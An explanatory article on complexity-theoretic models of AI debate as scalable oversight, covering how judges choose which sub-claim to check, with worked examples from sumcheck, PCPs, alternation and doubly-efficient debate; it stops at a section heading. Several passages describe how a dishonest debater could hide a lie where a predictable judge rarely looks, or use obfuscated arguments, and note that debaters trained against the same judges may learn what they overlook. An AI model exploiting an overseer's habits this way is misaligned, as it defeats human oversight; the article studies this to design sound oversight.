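# How the judge chooses what to check in complexity-theoretic models of AI debate

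## The judge as a verifier

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a claim, and a judge, who may be a human or a model standing in for one, decides which of them won. The verdicts are used to train the systems to win debates, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers class it as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a modest aim, which is that a debate between two models may bring out facts that let a weaker judge tell a stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones.

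Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument instead of comparing the two places in every respect, and a debater who abandons it, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first felt sure.

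All of this assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 2018 paper treats that assumption as an empirical claim to be tested in each setting.

Debate can narrow a dispute about a large piece of work to a single fact that a human can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one debater submits a large code change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and the coder responds by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, saying that a library call doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. A human can now settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the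 code change. The reviewer's objections led the human to that fact, so the verdict is only as reliable as the reviewer's choice of what to challenge.

### A claim and its tree

To prove anything about such a game, theorists replace the conversation with a tree. Alice makes and defends the claim at the top, which she rests on *q* sub-claims. Each of these rests on *q* more, and so on for *d* steps, down to claims simple enough for a human to judge. The tree has width *q* and depth *d*.

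*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) connects the levels with an aggregator, a simple algorithm that all parties accept in advance. It takes the truth values of the sub-claims and returns the truth value of the claim above them. If its inputs are correct, its output must be correct too. The aggregator may also refuse a breakdown that is too hard to verify, in which case the debater who proposed it loses. The simplest aggregator is AND, where the claim holds only if every sub-claim holds. Another is majority vote, where a statistical assumption might count as justified if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it.

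Any step-by-step computation has a tree of this kind. The claim that a record of *T* steps contains no mistake is the AND of two sub-claims, one for each half of the record, and each half splits again until single steps remain. The tree has width 2 and depth log₂ *T*, so a record of about a million steps needs twenty halvings.

A full tree has *q<sup>d</sup>* claims at the bottom. With width 10 and depth 6 that is a million, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of debate. Debate therefore recurses on one selected sub-claim at each step and leaves the others unexamined. Alice breaks down only the claims that the debate reaches. In a tree of width 8 and depth 3, she writes 24 sub-claims, three of them are selected one after another, and the human judges the last.

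The verifier is an idealized judge, a limited procedure that reads the debaters' messages, asks for human judgment on a few questions and outputs a verdict. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a trustworthy verdict using two probabilities, *c* > 1/2 and *s* < 1/2.

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest Alice gets the verifier to accept with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
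- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest Bob holds the probability of acceptance to *s* or less, whatever Alice does.

The verifier thus rejects a false claim with probability at least 1 − *s*. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces both kinds of error. The definition also limits the running time of the honest debaters and the verifier, and the number of questions the verifier may refer to human judgment. It sets no limit on the dishonest side's computation.

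Soundness is a demanding requirement because it must hold whatever Alice does, even if she builds a false claim specifically to get past the judge. A judge who catches most of the false claims that happen to come up may therefore still not be sound.

### Three things called a query

Papers often measure the verifier's work in queries, but they use the word for different acts. A transcript query reads one bit of what the debaters wrote. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts these, and defines the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read to decide it correctly. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, which is a network of simple logic gates. Bob either accepts or writes the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads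 the address, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they are consistent. The total number of bits read is log₂ of the number of gates, plus 3. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, the verifier reads 23 bits, of which 20 are the gate's address and three are Alice's values.

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in a single step, without showing how the answer was reached. The 2023 paper models human judgment as an oracle, so each oracle query is a question put to human judgment. The paper's main result is that, under suitable assumptions, a verifier can check any polynomial-time computation with a number of oracle queries that does not grow with the length of the computation. For example, if a model drafts a contract, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

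The third act is choosing which sub-claim to pursue, which is counted as neither reading nor asking. The selection rule determines who makes this choice and how. None of the following rules leaves it to the human. In the circuit protocol, Bob chooses, and the verifier reads where he points. In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Alice chooses after Bob has put a probability on each of her sub-claims. Under Li and colleagues' rule, Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on how sensitive the conclusion is to each one.

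### A judge in two parts

Many of the models split the judge into a procedure and a human. The procedure follows the protocol's rules, which determine what it checks, and computes the verdict. The human answers when asked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the verifier as an efficient algorithm that calls on human judgments, which define what counts as correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the same division, with an oracle in the human's role. A debater can halt the debate, and the verifier then rules on the disputed claim with the oracle's help.

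Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which humans do little of the judge's work. A researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students writes a plan for reviewing the literature. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgment and so requires an oracle query. Alice carries out the plan, and for one study she predicts a probability of 3/4 that a human would find such a flaw. Bob disputes the number, so human raters judge whether that study has the flaw. The verifier compares the share who see it with 3/4, and Alice wins if the two are close enough. The raters don't choose which study or step to check, and they don't decide who wins.

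The debaters also query the oracle, but they do this by predicting what a human would answer, based on what they learned in training. Only the verifier's queries take human time, which is why the protocols are designed to need few of them.

Separating the human who answers questions from the verifier that selects them makes the proofs possible, but it also leaves out two ways a real judge can fail. The human cannot answer wrongly if human answers define correctness, and cannot choose the wrong thing to check because the verifier makes that choice. The 2023 paper lets the answers vary at random, but leaves open what happens when the oracle is plainly wrong on some questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead makes the human the verifier, in a setting where a person reviews a single model's answer. Its guarantees therefore need two more error rates for each round, which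 are how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposes that a human read the whole debate and decide who won. In their mathematical analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and show that optimal play before such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. In both versions, the debaters decide what the debate is about. In amplification, a related proposal, a human breaks the question into sub-questions. Irving and colleagues count it as an advantage of debate that it can work where finding good sub-questions is beyond human ability. Their concerns about human judges are mostly about the answers they give, since judges may favour conclusions they already believe or fail to follow an argument full of unfamiliar concepts. The paper hardly discusses whether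 people would be good at choosing what to examine, because the debaters make that choice.

### Eight sub-claims, three levels

The choice of which sub-claim to check can determine whether a false claim is caught. In a small example, Alice asserts a claim that is true only if all eight of its sub-claims are true, so the aggregator is AND. Seven are true and one is false, which makes her claim false. The false sub-claim rests on eight others, one of which is also false, and the pattern repeats once more. At the bottom are 8³ = 512 claims that a human could judge, and exactly one is false. The debate follows one path down and ends with one oracle query. Alice loses only if the path takes the false sub-claim at all three levels, because everything beneath a true sub-claim is true and she can defend it honestly.

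Suppose first that the selection is uniformly random. It hits the false sub-claim with probability 1/8 at each level, and reaches the flaw with probability (1/8)³, or 1/512. Alice cannot make this probability any lower, because she needs at least one false sub-claim at each level to keep up a false claim, and adding more only raises her risk. Li and colleagues prove the general version, in which a number that measures the aggregator's sensitivity replaces the 8. For AND over eight sub-claims that Alice calls true, that number is 8.

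Repeating the game raises the guaranteed 1/512 chance of catching a lie, because an honest Alice never loses and so a single loss exposes a false claim. But 512 independent runs catch the lie only about 63 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes about 1,530 runs. Reading all 512 bottom claims would catch it for certain, so blind sampling is worse than a full check when the aggregator is AND, which a single false claim can make false.

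If Bob chooses which sub-claim to check and knows where the flaw is, he names the false sub-claim all three times, and Alice loses each time. His success depends entirely on that knowledge. If he can tell that the argument has a flaw but cannot feasibly locate it, he is back to guessing. This kind of argument is called an *obfuscated argument*.

Finally, the judge can choose by hunch, pursuing whichever sub-claim looks most doubtful. This may work well. A judge who picks the false sub-claim half the time at each level reaches the flaw in one debate out of eight, which is 64 times better than chance. But Alice can exploit hunches she can predict. If the judge always pursues the sub-claim with the most surprising statistic, Alice puts the lie in a duller one, and the probability of catching her drops to zero, however often the debate is repeated. A partly predictable judge does little better.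 If the judge picks dull sub-claims only one time in fifty, and Alice hides the flaw in a dull one at every level, the chance of reaching it is 1 in 125,000.

A judge who doesn't know where the flaw is can't avoid this problem with any set of preferences. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so at least one sub-claim is checked with probability 1/8 or less, and any departure from equal odds pushes some sub-claim below 1/8. A lemma of Li and colleagues extends this to every aggregator by showing that, however a checker divides its attention, some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion gets no more than a fixed small share of it. To exploit this, Alice must know the judge's habits and be free to place the flaw where she likes, and an untrained debater might not meet either condition. But a debater that trains against the same judges over many debates has both the opportunity and the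 incentive to learn what they overlook.

The query counts are the same in all three versions. Naming one of eight sub-claims takes 3 bits, so the path of three choices takes 9, and the human answers one question at the end. But the chance of catching the lie ranges from 0 to 1, depending on who picks the path. What conditions must a selection rule meet to catch a false claim whatever its defender does, and do people's choices meet them?

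## Theorems before AI debate: random questions and competing provers

AI debate draws on two methods that complexity theorists found long before it was proposed. Both let a weak verifier reliably judge a large claim by checking only a small part of it. In the first, the verifier asks a single prover random questions. In the second, two provers argue against each other, and their disagreement is used to find the part worth checking.

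Work on single provers starts with the interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the mid-1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with an efficient verifier that may toss coins. The prover has Alice's role, but there is no Bob to expose a lie, so soundness has to come from the verifier's coin tosses.

### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, shows how random questions can do this. Alice claims to know the total of a polynomial *f* over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With *m* variables, the total has 2<sup>*m*</sup> terms, too many for the verifier to add up, but the verifier can compute *f* at any single point.

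The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The field of seven elements consists of the numbers 0 to 6, and each result is its remainder after division by 7, so 5 + 6 = 4. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, uses this field and the polynomial *f*(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. When each variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial's four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true total is 4.

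1. Alice states the total.
2. She sends a polynomial in one variable, g₁(x), which she says equals *f*(x, 0) + *f*(x, 1). The true one is 2x + 1.
3. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most 1 and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the stated total.
4. The verifier draws a number t₁ at random from the seven and sends it to Alice. She must now defend a smaller claim, that *f*(t₁, 0) + *f*(t₁, 1) equals g₁(t₁).
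5. She sends g₂(x), which she says equals *f*(t₁, x). The verifier checks its degree, and checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) equals g₁(t₁).
6. The verifier draws t₂, works out *f*(t₁, t₂) for itself, and accepts if the result equals g₂(t₂).

Suppose the verifier draws 5 and then 3. An honest Alice passes every check. A dishonest Alice who claims a total of 5 passes all of them except the last:

| | True claim: total is 4 | False claim: total is 5 |
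|---|---|---|
| Alice's g₁ | 2x + 1 | 3x + 1 |
| g₁(0) + g₁(1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| g₁(5), the next claim | 4 | 2 |
| Alice's g₂ | x + 5 | 2x |
| g₂(0) + g₂(1) | 5 + 6 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| g₂(3) | 1 | 6 |
| *f*(5, 3) | 1, so accept | 1, so reject |

Alice has to send a false g₁, because the true one adds up to 4 and would fail the check against her false total. Her 3x + 1 agrees with the true 2x + 1 only at x = 0. If the verifier draws 0, the claim she has to defend next is true, and she can finish honestly. Any other draw leaves her with another false claim, and she has to lie again.

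Two different polynomials of degree at most *k* agree at no more than *k* points, so in a field of *p* elements Alice escapes in any one round with probability at most *k*/*p*, which here is 1/7. Adding this up over the rounds gives the usual bound of *mk*/*p*, here 2/7. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) points out that the bound can be refined. Alice needs to be lucky in the second round only if she wasn't in the first, so her true chance is 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/7) = 13/49, or about 27 percent instead of 29.

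A field of seven elements is far too small for real use. With 20 variables, degree 1 and a field of about 2<sup>128</sup> elements, the bound is around 6 in 10<sup>38</sup>, and the verifier evaluates *f* once instead of a million times.

Random selection did much worse in the tree of eight sub-claims, because Alice could confine her lie to one of them. Random questions work well in sumcheck because the algebra spreads any error in a polynomial across almost every point the verifier might ask about. For example, the lines 3x + 1 and 2x + 1 differ at six of the seven points, so a random question exposes the lie six times out of seven.

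### Commitment before the question

The order of the messages also matters. Suppose Alice learns before she sends g₁ that the verifier will draw 5. She still claims a total of 5, but now sends 5x. Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 5, which add up to the false total. Its value at 5 is 25, which equals 4 in this field and matches the true polynomial's value there. Her next claim is therefore true, she answers honestly from then on, and the verifier always accepts. She can do the same for any predicted draw except 4, because a straight line's value at 4 in this field depends only on the sum of its values at 0 and 1, which the verifier has already checked.

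A partly predictable verifier still catches Alice some of the time. If it draws 5 half the time, Alice can choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at 5, and she escapes half the time in the first round alone. In general, her chance of escaping a round is at most *k* times the probability of the verifier's most likely question. The protocol draws uniformly because that makes this probability as small as possible.

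*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) gives a proof of sumcheck's soundness that a computer can check. Its definitions include the requirement that only the verifier has access to the random numbers at the start, so the prover cannot predict the verifier's messages. The numbers don't have to stay secret, because sumcheck is a *public-coin* protocol, in which each of the verifier's messages is a fresh random draw. Alice may see t₁ as soon as her first polynomial is fixed, because it tells her nothing about t₂.

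Engineers often want a proof that needs no live verifier. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's coin flips with the output of a hash function, which is meant to be unpredictable until the input is fixed. If the prover's messages go into the hash, she has to settle on them before she can learn her question. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues mention a published description of the transform that failed to hash certain values, which left several implementations open to attack. Even a correctly described transform can fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) demonstrated an attack on a standard protocol that uses a concrete hash function.

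Both conditions also apply to debate whenever the sub-claim is chosen at random. Alice must write down all *q* sub-claims before the draw and be unable to change them afterwards. If she saw the draw first, she would put an honest sub-claim in the selected place and the lie in another.

### Proofs that a verifier reads at random

A sumcheck prover answers questions as they come, whereas a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a complete document that Alice commits to before the verifier reads any of it. The verifier tosses coins, and a fixed public rule turns the result into a short list of positions and a test that the bits at those positions must pass. In the basic form of PCP, the choice of positions depends only on the claim and the coins, so nothing Alice writes in the document can affect which parts the verifier reads.

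The PCP theorem, which Arora, Safra and others proved in 1992, applies to every claim in NP, the class of claims that have a reasonably short conventional proof. Alice can rewrite such a proof so that the verifier reads only a constant number of bits, each read being a transcript query, however long the proof is. The right document for a true claim always passes, while any document for a false claim fails with probability at least 1/2. The number of coin tosses grows only with the logarithm of the claim's length, and twenty tosses can pick one test out of about a million.

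The linearity test, a component of many PCPs, shows how so few reads can be enough. Part of the document is a table that should list the values of a linear function *f* on all bit strings of a certain length. Linear means that *f*(x) + *f*(y) = *f*(x + y), where the values are also bits and addition ignores carries. The verifier picks x and y at random, reads the entries for x, y and x + y, and checks that the first two add up to the third. If the table differs from every linear function in at least a tenth of its entries, the test fails at least a tenth of the time, so a few dozen repetitions will almost certainly detect the problem.

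A table with only one wrong entry will nearly always pass. This is harmless because the verifier never has to rely on a particular entry. To compute *f*(z), it draws a random r and adds the entries for z + r and r, both of which are probably correct. Random reading can therefore find any error in the table that is large enough to affect the result.

An ordinary argument lacks this protection, because a single false claim can invalidate it. Random reading would work only if Alice first rewrote the argument in a special code, which she can do only if the argument has a precise mathematical form.

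### Competing provers

With a second prover, the verifier can find a single flaw without any code. The underlying model comes from Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's 1981 work on *alternation*, which describes a machine with two types of step. The machine accepts at an existential step if at least one available move leads to acceptance, and at a universal step only if every available move does.

Such a computation can be read as a game in which Alice makes the existential moves and Bob makes the universal ones. For example, suppose Alice claims that some bit x equals every bit y. She names x first, and whichever bit she picks, Bob names the opposite one. The verifier compares the two bits and Alice loses, so the verifier catches the false claim with certainty and without tossing coins.

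If the order is reversed, Alice wins. The claim becomes that for every bit y there is a bit x that equals it, so Bob names y first and Alice copies it. Both games end with the same comparison, but here Alice chooses last. If a debate let her revise x after hearing Bob's reply, she could win the original game even though its claim is false.

A game of twenty such moves has 2<sup>20</sup> possible endings, and the verifier examines only the one that the players reach. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed that alternating machines running for polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Irving and colleagues' theorem about debate relies on this result. The selection rule leaves the verifier very little work, since it doesn't have to choose what to check. Bob's task is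 demanding, because he must find the right reply at every turn, and in the worst case he has to search through an exponential number of continuations.

The game also takes many turns. In 1997, Feige and Kilian showed that a single round is enough for all of PSPACE. In their version, a referee with private coins sends one question to each of two competing provers, and each answers without seeing the other's question or reply. Neither prover can tailor its answer to the other's, so secrecy partly replaces the sequence of moves in the longer game. However, their technique turns the computation into polynomials, which brings back the algebra of the single-prover tradition.

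### Finding the first disagreement

Refereed delegation puts competing provers to practical use. A client with little computing power sends the same program to several servers and wants the right output even if most of them cheat. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) that one honest server is enough, even if the client doesn't know which one it is. For any efficiently computable function, the number of rounds in their protocol grows with the logarithm of the running time. They also built a prototype, Quin, that handles Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

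Binary search is the natural way to reach a logarithmic number of rounds. Suppose Alice and Bob both run a 1,024-step program on the same input and report different outputs. Bob is honest, and Alice's run first goes wrong at step 700. The referee asks each of them for the state of the computation after step 512, and keeps the first half if the states differ or the second half if they match. Here they match, because Alice's first error comes later, so the referee keeps the second half.

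| Comparison | State after step | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | agree | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | agree | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | agree | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | agree | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | agree | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | differ | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | agree | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | agree | 699 to 700 |

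After ten comparisons, Alice and Bob agree on the state after step 699 but not after step 700. The referee carries out that one step and sees who is right. A program of 2,048 steps would need 11 comparisons, and one of about a trillion steps would need 40.

Alice can try to mislead the search by reporting states that don't match her own run. At the second comparison, for example, she might give the correct state for step 768, which sends the referee to the interval from 768 to 1,024. She then agrees with Bob at the start of that interval and still disagrees with him at the end, so somewhere in between she must pass from a correct state to an incorrect one. Every comparison preserves this condition, so the search always ends on a step she cannot justify, though she has some influence over which one.

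The state of a large program may fill gigabytes, so the servers send short fingerprints of it, computed with a collision-resistant hash function. Finding two states with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so Alice can't send a fingerprint now and later produce a different state that matches it. Commitment again makes the verdict reliable, but here it binds only a cheater with limited computing power.

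*Verde* (2025) applies the method to training machine-learning models, where two trainers claim to have run the same program but get different results. The trainers save checkpoints at intervals, and the referee finds the first one on which they differ. The trainers then re-run the segment leading up to it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until the segment is one training step. With 32 segments per round, two rounds would be enough for 1,024 steps, whereas halving would take ten, but the trainers exchange more fingerprints in each round.

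*Refereed Learning* (2025) uses two competing provers, one of them honest, to help a learner judge the quality of black-box models. The learner is significantly more accurate and uses far fewer resources than it could without them.

Binary search guarantees that the referee will check a step that matters, and neither side has to be good at spotting errors. But two honest runs must match exactly at every step, or the referee will investigate differences that don't come from a lie. Software can often meet this condition, but a chain of human judgments usually can't, because two careful people may answer the same question differently.

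### Relativization

Whether these theorems can help with AI debate depends on what they assume about the computation. A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when the provers and the verifier can all consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Such a theorem cannot depend on how the oracle produces its answers.

The best-known theorem on interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, fails this test. IP is the class of problems for which a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier. Shamir's proof of the theorem, from the early 1990s, uses sumcheck, which needs a polynomial. *Arithmetization* produces one by replacing each logic gate with arithmetic. "NOT x" becomes 1 − x, "x AND y" becomes xy, and "x OR y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The formula "x AND NOT y" turns into x(1 − y). Its sum over the four settings of x and y is 1, the number of settings that make the formula true.

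The polynomial and the formula always agree on the bits 0 and 1. But sumcheck ends by evaluating the polynomial at a random point of the field, such as x = 5 and y = 3. The verifier has the formula, so it can convert each gate to arithmetic and compute 5 × (1 − 3), which is 4 in the field of seven elements.

Now suppose the formula includes a human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and 20 bits identify the study. The final check then requires a judgment about a study whose number has a 5 or a 3 where a bit should be, but no such study exists for anyone to judge.

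That point has a well-defined value, because exactly one polynomial has degree at most 1 in each of the 20 variables and matches the human answer for every real study. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on all 2<sup>20</sup> answers, so the verifier would need about a million human judgments to compute it. If the verifier asked Alice for the value instead, it would have to trust her on the point it wanted to check.

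A cleverer proof won't remove the difficulty, because IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE with probability one when the oracle's answers are random. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) note that no single-prover proof can handle every computation with an oracle, although they build such proofs for some restricted classes. PCPs have the same problem, since their encoding also uses the computation's gates.

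The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE still holds when the verifier can consult human judgment, because its proof uses only the alternation game. Alice and Bob set ordinary bits in turn, and the verifier evaluates the formula once, on the bits they chose. If the formula calls for a human judgment, the verifier asks a human about a real study. Binary search also works with human judgment as long as the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, since the referee can carry out an oracle step by asking the oracle. Competition between provers doesn't guarantee that a protocol can work with human judgment, since Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol has two competing provers and still depends on arithmetization.

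The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to matter for AI safety. The team's argument is that researchers can question people but have no circuit for a person, so they cannot extend human judgment to the points of a finite field. A safety protocol that ends in a human verdict therefore has to treat that verdict as a black box. Chen and colleagues cite this position as a reason for the field's interest in debate.

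This is a rule of thumb, and how strongly it applies depends on the kind of final check. When correctness has a formal definition, as when a program checks a mathematical proof, no human oracle is involved and the algebraic methods can still be used. The requirement could also be too strict if human judgment has some regularity that a proof could exploit. Chen and colleagues pursue that possibility, partly because they doubt the assumptions that let debate treat human judgment as a black box, namely that the two models are equally able and have the right incentives, and that one of them tells the truth.

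Relativizing isn't sufficient either, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human judgment but doesn't limit what the debaters can work out for themselves. In the alternation game, Bob always finds a winning reply if one exists, but a real opponent may miss it when the argument is obfuscated.

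## Theorems where the opponent points to the flaw

In the alternation game, Bob defeats a false claim by finding a reply that Alice can't answer. Several debate protocols use Bob's reply to decide what the verifier checks. Alice commits to an argument, Bob names a place in it, and the verifier checks only that place. Because Bob makes the choice, Alice can't exploit any pattern in how the verifier would choose. The verifier accepts a false claim only if Bob names the wrong place or doesn't name one.

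### Quantified formulas and PSPACE

The polynomial-time algorithm that replaces the human judge in Irving and colleagues' analysis, *H*, reads a question *q* and whatever the debaters have written, and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. The longer the debate, the harder the questions that *H* can settle:

| Debaters' statements | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(q) | P |
| One | ∃x *H*(q, x) | NP |
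| Two | ∃x ∀y *H*(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … *H*(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … *H*(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice picks the values marked ∃ and tries to make *H* output 1. Bob picks the values marked ∀ and tries to make it output 0.

A debate over whether a smaller circuit could replace a given one takes two statements. Alice offers a smaller circuit as x. If it gives a different output from the original on any input, Bob names such an input as y, and the judge runs both circuits on it. The judge checks only that input, even though a circuit with 100 input bits has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs.

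When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, written DEBATE = PSPACE. It can't go beyond PSPACE because an ordinary computer can work out who wins by going through the possible debates one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the result to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976 and to the 1981 work on alternation. Irving and colleagues connected it to training by comparing NP to reinforcement learning, where people only have to recognise a good answer, and the classes above NP to games between models.

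Repeated halving turns a long computation into a quantified formula. Suppose a machine has 100 bits of memory, so it can pass through at most 2<sup>100</sup> states before repeating one. Alice claims that it gets from its starting state to an accepting one in 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Her claim holds if there is a middle state such that, for each half of the run, the machine gets from the state at the start of that half to the state at its end. Alice names the middle state and Bob chooses which half to dispute, so his "for every" moves point to where he thinks the flaw is. After 100 rounds the dispute concerns a single step, which the judge carries out.

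Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes. In a small example, Alice says there are seven primes below 16, but there are six. She must divide each disputed count between two halves of the range, and Bob names the half where she is lying.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
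| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge has done four additions and finishes with one primality test, which Alice's claim fails.

Bob's work is much harder than the judge's, because to name the right half in the first round he has to know how many primes each half contains. For numbers of 200 bits, the judge would do about 200 additions and one primality test, while the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Their theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs it as much as the liar does, to know the state of a machine halfway through an astronomically long run. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem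 in PSPACE, but the theorem does show that the judge's weakness need not be what limits debate.

### One objection decides the debate

The rule also restricts Bob. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, a debater says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By calling it the first, the debater accepts everything on the earlier pages. If the opponent defends the lemma by citing an earlier theorem, the debater can't reject earlier statements, so the dispute has to end at the lemma or at the inference that supports it.

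A human judge must also accept the restriction and decide the whole debate on the named point. This may not come naturally, since competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, while here one refuted point is enough to lose. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who hears a moving argument and a weaker one from the same debater may go on believing the moving one even after the other side shows that the weaker one was misleading. That judge is again choosing what counts, so the theorem no longer applies.

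The judge may not understand the step that Bob points to, because the disputed inference in the long proof may involve mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. Irving and colleagues think that a person with basic mathematics could still check whether a conclusion follows from agreed premises, but they expect readers to be uneasy about this, and they leave the question to experiment.

### Doubly-efficient debate

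A theorem about unlimited debaters allows protocols in which an honest model could win only by searching through every possible solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to rule this out in a 2023 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Their definition limits the honest debaters' time but not the dishonest side's, which captures the idea that lying should be harder than refuting a lie. A protocol is *doubly efficient* if honest debaters need only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less. The number of oracle queries must also grow more slowly than the size of the problem, and ideally stay constant.

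The simplest version assumes that human judgment on a given question is always the same. The debaters receive an input and a program, which may be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some instructions call for a human judgment. Alice claims that the program's answer is yes.

1. Alice writes out the complete record of the program's run. Wherever the program calls for a human judgment, she writes the answer she predicts a human would give.
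2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The verifier reads those entries. If the step is an ordinary instruction, the verifier carries it out. If the step is a human judgment, the verifier puts the question to a human.
4. Alice wins if the result matches what she wrote, and loses if it doesn't.

If the answer is yes, an honest Alice writes the true record, and every step in it passes. If the answer is no, her record must still end in yes, which the program wouldn't output, so at least one entry doesn't follow from the entries before it. Bob runs the program himself, compares the result with Alice's record, and names such an entry. Any false step loses Alice the debate, so Bob doesn't have to find the most important one.

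Suppose a literature review takes 10,000 steps, and at step 6,203 Alice wrongly writes that a human would see no clear flaw in a certain study. Bob names step 6,203, the verifier reads what Alice wrote about the study, and one person answers one question. A review of ten million steps would also need only one answer from one person.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for computations with limited memory. Alice states only the middle state of the run, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. Bob reports no states of his own, unlike in binary search between two servers. For a program of about a million steps, the verifier looks at about 20 states. This is little to read if the states are small, but with states of a million bits each, the verifier would have to read about 20 million bits. With the full record, the verifier reads a pointer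 of about 20 bits and the few entries it leads to.

In the table below, *T* is the number of steps, *S* the size of the memory and *l* the length of a question to the oracle. O(…) leaves out constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debaters' time | Verifier's time | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Full record | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |

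Honest debaters therefore do only slightly more work than someone who just runs the program. The log *T* factor comes from keeping track of positions in the record.

The full-record protocol is a form of *cross-examination* in which the opponent challenges one step of a written-out computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition also covers questioning separate copies of a debater, which this protocol doesn't need.

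The protocol works the same way when Alice has to devise the solution herself. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning without supplying a plan for the review. Alice then writes a plan, a step-by-step justification of it, and a record of carrying it out. Bob can challenge a step of either the justification or the review. The theorem covers any solution that a person could verify with a large but polynomial number of judgments.

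### Mistakes by honest Alice and by the human

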